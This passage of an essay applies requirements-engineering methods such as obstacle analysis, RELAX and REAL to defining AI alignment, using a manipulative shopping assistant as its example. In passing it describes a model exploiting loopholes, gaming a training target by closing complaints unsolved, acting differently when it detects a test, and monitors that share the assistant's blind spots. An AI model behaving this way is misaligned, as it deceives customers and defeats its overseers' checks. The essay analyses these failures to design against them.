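In KAOS, a method that van Lamsweerde and others developed, engineers divide a goal into subgoals until a single agent is responsible for each one. An agent can be a person, a device or a piece of software. In *Handling Obstacles in Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering*, van Lamsweerde and Letier call a subgoal a requirement if it is assigned to the new software and an assumption if it is assigned to any other agent. Engineers generally can't enforce assumptions.

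Requirements engineers might split the ban on manipulation into four subgoals. The first three are that the assistant makes no false claims about products, the website discloses the commission to customers before they pay, and the assistant does not repeat an offer a customer has refused. The fourth is an assumption that customers understand the disclosure.

KAOS allows such a division only if the subgoals, together with facts about the domain, guarantee the original goal. Here, that guarantee depends on the premise that an assistant doesn't manipulate people if it is truthful, discloses its interest and accepts refusals. The premise is false, because an assistant could meet all four subgoals and still flatter a lonely customer into buying a second pair of headphones.

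Dividing the goal into subgoals has therefore lost part of it, but has made the vagueness easier to discuss. People can now look for counterexamples to a specific premise instead of arguing endlessly about what "manipulate" means, and each counterexample suggests another subgoal.

### Asking what could go wrong

Van Lamsweerde and Letier observe that first drafts of goals tend to be too ideal. One of their examples is the goal that a journal's reviewers return their reviews within four weeks. Reviewers may miss that deadline because they have the wrong date in mind, the request got lost, or the author's file won't open. They call such conditions obstacles. An obstacle is like a boundary condition, except that it defeats a single goal instead of bringing two goals into conflict. Obstacles don't have to be intentional, which distinguishes obstacle analysis from the study of misuse cases.

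To find obstacles, engineers negate a subgoal and ask how the negation could come true. They can then weaken the subgoal, add a new one that prevents or limits the damage, or give the responsibility to a different agent. For the shopping assistant, the results might include these:

| Subgoal | Obstacle | Resolution |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant makes no false claims | The product catalogue is out of date | The assistant checks price and stock before mentioning them |
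| The website discloses the commission | The customer is shopping by voice and can't see the notice | The website reads the notice aloud |
| The assistant does not repeat a refused offer | The conversation is so long that the assistant can no longer read the refusal | A separate program records refusals and blocks the offer |
| The customer understands the notice | The customer is a child | An adult has to approve the purchase |

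Van Lamsweerde and Letier recommend doing this while the team is still writing requirements. Programmers usually handle exceptions much later, after the division of work between the software and its surroundings is fixed. At the earlier stage, the developer of the shopping assistant could still decide not to earn commissions, which would remove the main reason to manipulate anyone.

There can be too many obstacles to manage, so engineers resolve the ones that are both likely and critical, as van Lamsweerde recommends in *Risk-driven Engineering of Requirements for Dependable Systems*. Formal techniques can generate obstacles systematically, but Alrajeh, Kramer and colleagues say in *Generating obstacle conditions for requirements completeness* that the existing ones are resource-intensive or apply only in limited cases. Obstacle analysis also starts from the subgoals somebody wrote, so if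 "no flattery" isn't among them, nobody will look for what could defeat it.

Van Lamsweerde and Letier assessed their techniques on a real ambulance dispatching system whose failures had already been described in print. The example is demanding, but it isn't a fair test of whether the techniques help engineers foresee failures, because Van Lamsweerde and Letier knew what had gone wrong.

### How often is too often?

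Even a good ambulance service is sometimes late, so it meets its goal of arriving on time only to some degree. Letier and van Lamsweerde measure this degree in terms that have a meaning outside the model. For example, government standards in 1992 required London's ambulances to reach 95% of incidents within 14 minutes and 50% within 8 minutes.

Letier and van Lamsweerde call the response time, which varies from one incident to the next, a quality variable. The percentage that the service wants to raise is an objective function. Equations connect each goal's variables to those of its subgoals. For example, the response time is the sum of the time needed to send an ambulance, the expected journey time, and any delay on the way.

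The shopping assistant can have an objective function too, such as the share of its recommendations that manipulate the customer, with a target of at most 5%. Suppose a recommendation counts as manipulative if it contains a false claim, if the customer misses the notice about the commission, or if it repeats a refused offer. Say these happen in 1%, 4% and 2% of recommendations. If they are independent, the share with at least one of them is

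1 − (0.99 × 0.96 × 0.98) ≈ 6.9%

This total misses the target. Eliminating all false claims would reduce it only to 5.9%, but if reading the notice aloud cut the share of customers who miss it from 4% to 1%, the total would fall to 4.0%. The designers can also work backwards from the target to calculate that, if the other two rates stay the same, customers can miss the notice in no more than about 2% of recommendations.

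This is much more informative than the softgoal scores because every number refers to something people can count. They can check the estimates after release and correct the model.

The assumption of independence needs particular care. Letier and van Lamsweerde also studied a pump that keeps a mine from flooding. They found that the design used one water sensor both to start the pump and to raise the alarm if the pump failed, so a broken sensor could disable both. An AI monitor can have the same weakness. If a monitor independently catches 90% of the manipulative recommendations, the rate drops from 6.9% to 0.7%. If the monitor is a copy of the assistant and accepts the same misleading claims, the rate may hardly drop.

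The requirement has also weakened from "shall not manipulate" to "shall not manipulate too often". At the improved rate of 4%, an assistant that makes a million recommendations a day would manipulate 40,000 customers a day. In that figure, a customer who bought an unnecessary phone case counts the same as one who spent their life savings. Letier and van Lamsweerde partly avoid weakening the requirement by keeping the goal separate from its targets. The goal can remain an outright ban even if the developer sets the target at what it can currently achieve and tightens it later.

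For the ambulance service, they compared a paper-based system with two automated ones:

| System | Arrivals within 8 minutes | Arrivals within 14 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Paper-based | 30% | 84% |
| Automated call-taking and choice of ambulance | 47% | 93% |
| Automated dispatch as well | 52% | 95% |

Only the last system meets both targets. But its results would fall to 45% and 90% if failures to dispatch ambulances and wrong information about which ones are free became several times as common. The inputs were plausible but fictitious, and Letier and van Lamsweerde meant the results to help people choose between designs, not to predict performance. They had applied the method to two systems and said it still needed checking against real operational data.

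### How far may a requirement bend?

Some systems can't meet all their requirements when a network fails or an emergency takes priority. *RELAX* (Whittle, Sawyer and colleagues) presents a language for stating in advance which requirements can be relaxed and how. Its main example is a smart home for a 65-year-old with high blood pressure. The fridge is supposed to communicate with all the food packages in it. Under the relaxed requirement, it communicates with "as many" as possible, so the home can divert resources during an emergency.

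An engineer using RELAX first asks whether a requirement must always hold. If it must, it is an invariant and is left unchanged. Otherwise, the engineer lists the environmental conditions that could make it hard to meet, the sensors that can detect them, how the sensor readings relate to those conditions, and the other requirements that would be affected. If the uncertainty justifies it, the engineer adds a phrase to the requirement such as "as early as possible" or "as close as possible to".

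The ban on manipulation should be an invariant. The requirement to disclose the commission might be relaxed a little, for example when the website's speech system is down. The engineer could write that the website shall disclose the commission as early as possible after a recommendation.

RELAX interprets phrases like "as early as possible" with fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be true to any degree between 0 and 1. The degree falls as the delay grows but never reaches zero, so a disclosure one month after the purchase would still technically comply. To rule that out, the engineer has to add a fixed limit, such as "before the customer pays".

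The list of sensors is probably the most useful thing RELAX produces for this goal. The website can detect that a notice appeared on the screen, but no sensor detects whether the customer understood it or whether the assistant manipulated them. Whittle and colleagues list finding such gaps as one benefit of the method, since a system can adapt only to what it can monitor.

RELAX deliberately doesn't list the permitted alternatives, so that a system can adapt in ways nobody foresaw. This flexibility is useful in a fridge but dangerous in a model that exploits loopholes, because the model may treat circumstances as justification for bending a requirement whenever that makes its task easier.

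Engineers can also relax a requirement too much. Whittle and colleagues describe a minimum intake of liquid as life-critical for Mary. Yet under their relaxed requirement, the home only has to come as close as possible to the minimum and to reach it "eventually", with no deadline. They worked from an industrial partner's description of the home and simulated the stakeholders' decisions themselves, and Mary's doctor might well have objected to this one.

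### Gaps with an owner and a deadline

Some questions about manipulation have no good answer yet, and a specification should mark each one with a TBD in the form that IEEE requires. An entry for the shopping assistant might ask whether flattery counts as manipulation. The question is open because reviewers disagreed about 40 of 200 flattering replies in a trial. To settle it, the reviewers will discuss those 40 replies with customers and write a rule. The head of product policy is responsible for getting this done by the day before the assistant can take payments.

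The entry keeps people from forgetting the question, but the assistant still has to reply to customers before it is settled. IEEE doesn't require a provisional answer, because unfinished software normally has no users. For an AI product that is already in use, the entry should include a provisional answer, such as not complimenting the customer until there is a rule.

Prototypes help engineers clarify vague goals. IEEE says customers are more likely to react to a prototype than to read a specification and comment on it. Engineers can take some requirements directly from a prototype, such as the layout of a screen, and infer others by experimenting with it. IEEE also says specifications based on prototypes tend to change less during development, though it gives no figures.

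Manipulation is hard to test with a prototype because a person under someone's influence may not notice it. A sensible trial would also show the conversation to other people, and tell the participants afterwards what the assistant had been instructed to sell. IEEE recommends that customers and suppliers write the specification together, since usually neither can write a good one alone. Both are needed here because the developer knows the assistant's instructions and customers know what they would resent.

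A formal change process protects the answers once people have agreed on them. Suppose the team bans flattery, and the sales department later asks to allow it because customers give flattering assistants higher ratings. The process requires somebody to make the request openly and somebody else to approve it, though it can't prevent a bad decision. A company can still approve one small exception after another until little of the ban is left.

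### Obstacle analysis for machine learning

*From Failure to Alignment* (Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues, June 2026) adapts KAOS to systems that learn from data. Its framework, REAL, starts from the premise that such systems will inevitably fail sometimes and that each failure contains information about the requirements.

Engineers first search for failures. They write a grammar, which is a set of rules for combining actors, surroundings and behaviours into test scenarios, and a program evolves scenarios that are increasingly likely to break a requirement. They set aside failures that occur under conditions the system was never meant to handle.

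They then group the remaining failures, identify the obstacle behind each group and choose a repair. In Zave and Jackson's terms, they can change the specification S, the requirements R or the stated domain assumptions K. For a learning system, changing S may involve the training data, the model or the software around it. After the repair, they search again.

Bennaceur and colleagues tested REAL on a simulated car that brakes for pedestrians. The car consistently failed to detect children with enough confidence to brake. It also had trouble with fog, and occasionally with bright clothing and short distances. The researchers tried several repairs:

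| Repair | Result |
|---|---|
| Larger detection model | Accuracy score rose from 0.47 to 0.55, but detection took 28% longer and the car still braked too late at short distances |
| Further training on 1,000 examples of children | Collisions in the scenarios that had failed fell from 100% to 0% in normal weather |
| Further training on 50 examples of failures | Almost no improvement |
| Gentle braking at 30% confidence, full braking above 85% | Collisions with children fell from 100% to 8% (2 of 25 runs) |

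They also revised the requirements to specify how much visibility the car needs and how confident it must be before it brakes. The table shows why it helps to consider several kinds of repair. An engineer who thought only about accuracy would have chosen the larger model, which made the car slower to react.

Two collisions in only 25 runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 26%. No real stakeholders took part, and the researchers grouped the failures mostly by hand. They acknowledge that they didn't compare REAL with another process, so the improvements may come from standard techniques that engineers would have tried anyway. They also can't guarantee that the cycle ends, because one repair may cause a new failure. For example, one version of the detector missed fewer children but caused more unnecessary braking.

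The REAL paper leaves language models to future work, but the method could plausibly be applied to the shopping assistant. A grammar could generate scenarios by combining kinds of customers, products and sales incentives, such as a recently bereaved customer, an expensive subscription and a monthly sales target. If the assistant exploited the customer's grief, the developer could train it on similar conversations, delay such purchases by a day, or add a requirement not to make sales offers to people who mention a death.

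The difficulty is noticing the failure. A simulator can detect a collision automatically, but someone has to judge whether a conversation was manipulative. REAL therefore still needs a definition or a fit criterion to start from, and any faults in it carry over.

Developers could also abuse the freedom to change domain assumptions. A carmaker can reasonably say that a car isn't designed for extreme fog. But a developer could stop counting failures by declaring that the assistant isn't designed for bereaved customers, while continuing to serve them. Somebody who doesn't profit from sales should approve any such change, and the website should enforce the new assumption.

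### How good is the evidence?

The evidence for these methods comes mostly from their inventors working through one or two examples. None of the studies of KAOS, partial satisfaction, RELAX or REAL described here gave one team the method and another an ordinary review, then counted what each missed. Such an experiment would be fairly easy to run with the shopping assistant, since researchers could plant manipulative behaviour in it beforehand.

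A method's popularity is a poor substitute for such a test, since many teams use weighted averages that nobody can check. The worked examples show that the methods can expose specific faults, such as the shared sensor in the mine, but not how often an ordinary team would find such faults, or whether it could have found them with less effort by discussing the design for an afternoon.

### What carries over to alignment

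A trained model is hard to place in KAOS's division between requirements and assumptions because it is software, but assigning it the subgoal "do not pressure customers" doesn't make it pursue that subgoal. Engineers should therefore treat what they ask of a model as an assumption and look for obstacles to it, as they would for an employee or a customer. Where they can, they should also give the responsibility to a simpler program, such as the one that blocks refused offers, which works whatever goal the assistant pursues.

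Obstacle analysis partly answers Kaindl and Ferdigg's concern that requirements theory doesn't cover systems that form their own goals, because it doesn't need a theory of how such goals arise. An engineer can write "the assistant prioritizes making the sale over being honest" as an obstacle and ask what would limit the damage. But the resolution may not work against a system far more capable than its designers.

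The methods also depend on having stakeholders who can judge a prototype, time to revise it, and failures that people survive. Requirements engineers usually work under these conditions, but alignment may not provide them.

Stakeholders may be unable to judge the result if the assistant knows far more than they do or is very persuasive. Prototypes, regret surveys, and softgoals that depend on people's impressions then lose much of their value. Dividing the goal still helps, because customers can know whether they were told about the commission even if they can't tell whether they were manipulated. So does RELAX's list of sensors, because it shows which parts of the goal nobody can observe.

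Change control and the REAL cycle may come too late if a model goes to millions of users at once or people quickly come to depend on it, leaving no time to revise. The methods that remain useful are those engineers can finish before release. They can do obstacle analysis on paper before any model exists, estimate partial satisfaction to help choose between designs, and set a failure level before anyone has a result to defend. An open TBD is more dangerous in this situation, so its provisional answer should be cautious.

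Failures that people may not survive are the hardest case. REAL relies on learning from failures, so for these failures engineers can use it only in simulation, where a model may behave differently because it detects the test. A softgoal's standard of "little evidence against" isn't reassuring if the first clear evidence would be a catastrophe. Engineers can still use RELAX to identify the requirements that must always hold, but it can't make a model meet them.

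Engineers have long used partial satisfaction for goals about preventing rare disasters. Letier and van Lamsweerde mention a train control system whose goal was an average of about a billion hours between hazards, or roughly 114,000 years. Nobody can observe that directly, so engineers usually calculate such figures from the failure rates of the parts, assuming the parts fail independently. No comparable rates exist for the aims of a trained model, and copies of the same model are unlikely to fail independently.

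Obstacle analysis is probably the most useful method because it doesn't need past failures to learn from and it produces limits that don't depend on the model's aims. But these limits can't protect every goal. A simple program can disclose a commission, block a refused offer or delay a purchase until morning, but it can't recognize a suspiciously well-timed compliment. For that part of the goal, people still have to rely on the assistant itself or on somebody's judgement of what it wrote.

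## Which criteria can be given up, and for what use?

A definition can be useful even if it fails several of IEEE's criteria. Researchers have studied alignment for years without agreeing on what the word means. Deciding which criteria a definition can do without requires knowing what each criterion achieves, which is unclear even for ordinary software.

### Rules of writing and their results

*Requirements Quality Research* (Frattini, Montgomery and colleagues, 2023) examined 57 publications on rules for writing requirements, such as keeping sentences short. Seventeen mentioned no effect on later work such as programming or testing. Nineteen of the other 40 only assumed an effect, 10 cited somebody else's evidence and 11 offered their own. None measured the money or time lost when a rule is broken.

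One researcher sorted the publications, and a second checked a small sample and agreed with 83% of his decisions. Some counts may therefore be slightly off, but the gap is too large for that to matter much. *The Software Engineering Simulations Lab* (2025) still finds little evidence on the effects of individual rules, and *Adopting Use Case Descriptions for Requirements Specification* (2025) doubts that many supposed defects matter to practitioners. The NaPiRE survey linked incomplete requirements to failed projects, but relied on people's opinions.

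Frattini and colleagues propose judging a requirement by its effects. Suppose a customer asks for a feature without saying who will use it. The customer has the receptionist in mind, but the developer assumes it is for patients. The omission affects understanding, because readers interpret the requirement differently. It may not affect how long the programming takes, if both groups would use much the same screen. The effects also depend on context, since a developer who shares an office with the customer will probably ask who the feature is for. Finally, the misunderstanding creates extra work, because somebody has to rewrite the feature.

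On the fitness-for-purpose view, a requirement is good if it serves the activities that use it. *Measuring the Fitness-for-Purpose of Requirements* (Frattini, Fischbach and colleagues, 2024) lists 24 such activities, including testing and estimating effort, and 16 attributes for judging those activities, such as duration and correctness. The same property can help one activity and hinder another. For example, sketches of the screen make requirements easier to understand but harder to maintain, because screen designs change a lot early in a project.

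### The case against the passive voice

Textbooks advise against the passive voice because a requirement such as "All transaction details shall be obtained" doesn't say who has to obtain them. In 2014 Henning Femmer and two colleagues tested whether this matters. They gave 15 university students seven requirements each, in the active voice for seven students and in the passive for eight. For each requirement, the students drew a domain model, a diagram of the people and things involved and the relationships between them. Students with passive requirements missed 7.9 relationships on average, and the others missed 4.1. This difference was statistically significant, but the differences in missed people and things were not.

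*A Second Look at the Impact of Passive Voice Requirements* (Frattini, Fucci and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed the data and found a much weaker effect of passive voice. The new analysis allowed for two other explanations of the original result. Each student had seen only one version, so the passive group may have included weaker students. A student who left a thing out of the diagram also had to leave out every line to it, so some of the missing relationships followed from other mistakes.

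For *Applying Bayesian Data Analysis for Causal Inference about Requirements Quality*, Frattini, Fucci and colleagues (2024) ran a new experiment with 25 participants, mostly from industry, who each worked with both kinds of sentence. Frattini, Fischbach and colleagues (2024), in *Replications, Revisions, and Reanalyses*, report both results for missing relationships:

| Data | Passive voice: more missing | Passive voice: fewer missing | No difference |
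|---|---|---|---|
| 15 students, reanalysed | 34% | 17% | 48% |
| 25 participants, new experiment | 45% | 25% | 30% |

These percentages come from statistical models that predict how two diagrams would compare if only the wording differed. Even if the passive voice had no effect, one diagram would often be worse than the other by chance. The relevant figure is therefore the difference between "more" and "fewer", which is 17 percentage points for the students and 20 in the new experiment, with "more" higher in both cases.

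Frattini and colleagues warn that the two rows are not directly comparable, because the models make different assumptions about what else causes mistakes. These assumptions greatly affect the results. For the same 15 students, a model that ignores all other causes gives 51% more and 15% fewer, while one the researchers consider better founded than their first reanalysis gives 39% and 14%. The passive voice probably leads people to miss some relationships, but it is hardly a serious defect.

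The 25 participants also worked with requirements that contained ambiguous pronouns. In one, a unit stores data for scientific evaluation, and "it" has to comply with certain principles of data storage, where "it" could mean the unit, the data or the evaluation. The model predicts that an ambiguous pronoun leads to more wrongly drawn relationships than a clear sentence in 44.6% of comparisons, and to fewer in 5.2%. For the passive voice, the figures are 11.5% and 10.5%, which is practically no effect. Frattini and colleagues therefore advise companies to look for ambiguous pronouns and not to give the passive voice special attention.

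This result supports the criterion that a requirement should have only one reading, at least when people read single sentences and can't ask a colleague. Documents about alignment can contain the same fault. "The agent shall not alter the monitor unless it is malfunctioning" can be read as allowing a malfunctioning agent to alter its monitor. Replacing "it" with "the monitor" fixes this in a few seconds.

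### Defects that may help

*How Requirements Quality Makes (or Breaks) Traceability Link Recovery* (Hey and Frattini, 2026) studies programs that match requirements to the code that implements them. Hey and Frattini checked 189 descriptions of software features, from a tourism system and a healthcare system, for 28 supposed defects, then ran five such programs on the descriptions. Long sentences, negations and pronouns made the programs less accurate. Implementation details, which guides usually treat as a defect, seemed to improve accuracy, perhaps because they contain words that also appear in the code.

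Twelve of the 28 defects were too rare or too unevenly spread to analyse. Hey and Frattini report that 13 of the other 16 had at least a weak effect on at least one of four measures of accuracy. But a defect with no effect would meet their threshold for "weak" about half the time on any one measure, so chance could account for much of that count. The harm from long sentences and pronouns is better established than the benefit from implementation details, which was slight and not statistically significant.

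Engineers report similar mixed effects. For *Identifying relevant Factors of Requirements Quality*, Frattini (2024) interviewed eight engineers at the telecommunications company Ericsson. They said that requirements which prescribe a solution, rather than only describing the problem, lead to misunderstandings and gaps in testing, but also make it easier to estimate effort and plan the work. These are opinions from a single company, and Frattini wrote or co-wrote most of the studies described here, so replication by other groups would be useful.

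### Criteria that compete

No document could fully meet every criterion, even if all were worth having. In *Identifying and Measuring Quality in a Software Requirements Specification*, Davis, Overmyer and colleagues (1993) compiled 24 qualities from earlier lists and said that writers can achieve any one of them, but often by sacrificing others. For example, formal notation reduces ambiguity but can leave customers unable to judge what they are approving. Medina Mora and Denger (2003), in *Requirement Metrics*, add that repeating information can remove an ambiguity but makes the document redundant.

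Davis and colleagues advise each project to agree on which qualities matter most. They suggest a weight of 1 each for being unambiguous, correct and understandable, and 0.7 each for being complete and verifiable. Medina Mora and Denger give a weighted average as the formula for combining the scores. With only these five qualities, a document with full marks for four of them and zero for correctness scores 3.4/4.4, or 77%. A weighted average can't show which criteria are indispensable, because a document can score quite well even if it describes a product that nobody wants.

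In alignment, the hardest trade-off is between being easy to check and covering everything that matters. Suppose a house buyer asks an AI assistant to summarize a surveyor's report. The developer could choose any of these requirements for the summary:

| The summary shall... | How a tester can check it | What it could still do wrong |
|---|---|---|
| serve the buyer's interests | No agreed method | Nothing, in principle |
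| not mislead the buyer | Experts read it and sometimes disagree | Bury the buyer in accurate detail |
| mention every defect the surveyor rated urgent | Compare it with the ratings | Omit a minor defect that matters to this buyer, such as a step that a wheelchair can't cross |
| not contradict the report | Compare each sentence with the report | Omit the damp in the cellar |

The requirements near the bottom are easier to check, but they allow more bad summaries. The developer could add "and shall not omit anything important" to the last one. That would cover the damp and the step, but "important" is the kind of vague adjective that INCOSE's rules exclude, and testers would again have to ask experts.

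The developer can reduce this trade-off by spending more on testing, or by keeping a broad requirement next to several narrow ones. Some improvements involve no trade-off, such as clarifying the pronoun in the rule about the monitor. The trade-off becomes unavoidable only after the writers have made the easy repairs.

### Four uses of a definition

Fitness for purpose suggests choosing criteria according to how people will use a definition. None of the studies above examined definitions of alignment, so the choices in this table are inferences from how people use such definitions.

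| Use | Indispensable | Can be relaxed |
|---|---|---|
| Directing research | A clear boundary with neighbouring problems | Verifiability, completeness, consistency |
| Serving as a training target | Consistency, and completeness about whatever training rewards | A pass mark, a single reading for outsiders |
| Deciding on a release | Verifiability, consistency, and a single reading for testers | Completeness, if the gaps are listed |
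| Writing a law or contract | A single reading of who owes what to whom, traceability, and verifiability by outsiders | Completeness, and exact wording where a court can interpret |

**Research.** Researchers need to know which work belongs to their problem. Under the intent definition, teaching a model more medicine isn't alignment research, but finding out whether it is trying to help the patient is. People can use this distinction even though nobody can yet measure what a model is trying to do. If researchers followed IEEE's advice and dropped every idea that lacks a test, they could never work on a problem where the goal is to find the test. Gaps in a definition do little harm if researchers know about them, and a conflict between two demands can be a good research topic.

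When a definition is used for training, developers can train the model on comparisons. If a grader can tell which of two answers is better, nobody has to decide which answers are good enough. The definition's wording can also be fairly loose, because the model learns from scores and examples. In Anthropic's experiments, even stories about well-behaved AIs reduced blackmail.

But contradictory scores teach a model conflicting habits, and gaps in the target are dangerous because training pushes the model towards anything that earns a high score. Suppose a company rewards a customer service assistant for every complaint it closes. The target has to cover complaints closed without being solved. Researchers could leave that gap open for years, but a model may learn to exploit it in a single training run. Developers can train a model without being able to trace a score to its source, though tracing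 helps them find such faults.

A release decision must be yes or no by a deadline, so testers need a requirement they can finish checking in time. For example, a company might require that a shopping agent make no unapproved payments in 10,000 test purchases. Testers can finish this check, and they can calculate beforehand how likely a faulty agent is to pass.

This requirement covers only one hazard, which is acceptable if the company lists the hazards it hasn't tested and doesn't call an agent "aligned" for passing. Consistency is harder to give up, because no model can meet two conflicting release requirements, and somebody will probably waive one as a deadline approaches.

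**Law and contracts.** The readers of a contract may have opposite interests, so a vague word that would lead to a discussion in a research group can lead to a lawsuit in which each side argues for the reading that suits it. It also matters how widely the text will be used. Davis and colleagues give the example of "generate a dial tone", which is clear to telephone engineers who work in one country, because a national standard fixes the frequency, but ambiguous to those who work internationally, because the standards conflict. Likewise, a developer and a buyer could both think "aligned with the user's intent" is clear and discover that it is ambiguous only when the buyer's customers sue.

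A court may also need to know which version of a behaviour specification applied on the day of an incident and what its authors wanted to prevent. Traceability is therefore indispensable, as is a check that someone other than the developer can carry out. Completeness matters less, because courts can supply some missing terms. Legislators can't foresee every product, so they can use "reasonable", which INCOSE's rules forbid, and let judges work out its meaning case by case. Leaving terms to a court or regulator works only if it has the authority to decide and access to the evidence.

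### Does every vague definition pass?

Fitness for purpose is a stricter criterion than it may seem. Under Frattini and colleagues' theory, someone who defends a vague definition by naming a purpose it suits must also say which activity the definition affects, how to measure that activity, and what the effect is.

A company could test such claims by, for example, giving 40 reviewers the same 100 transcripts of an AI agent at work, some of which contain planted misconduct. Half the reviewers would use a vague definition of alignment and half a more exact one. If the reviewers with the vague definition disagreed with each other more often and missed more of the misconduct, that definition would be unfit for release decisions, even if researchers found it useful. If both groups did equally well, the vagueness would have done no detectable harm in this task.

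A definition that is adequate for one use also has to be assessed separately for any other. Researchers can tolerate a loose definition, but that looseness is a fault when the definition is used to decide what to buy. The European Parliament chose Anthropic's models partly because the company described them as value-aligned, which shows how easily a research term can become a reason to buy a product.

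Hey and Frattini consider a supposed defect negligible if it harms no later activity. This is sensible, but a defect that nobody has tested shouldn't be treated like one that experiments have shown to be harmless. Most rules of writing are untested. For these, it is reasonable to compare the effort of following the rule with the harm that breaking it might do. Clearing up a pronoun is worth doing without any evidence. Translating a whole behaviour specification into logic could take months, so a company should first look for evidence that it helps. If a mistake could be catastrophic, waiting for an experiment may be riskier than following the rule without evidence.

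The objection does reveal one weakness. Fitness for purpose doesn't settle whose purposes count. A company that mainly wants good publicity could choose a definition of alignment so vague that no product can fail it, and that definition would suit the company's purpose very well. However, customers and regulators also use the definition to decide whether to trust the product, and a definition that every product meets doesn't help them decide.
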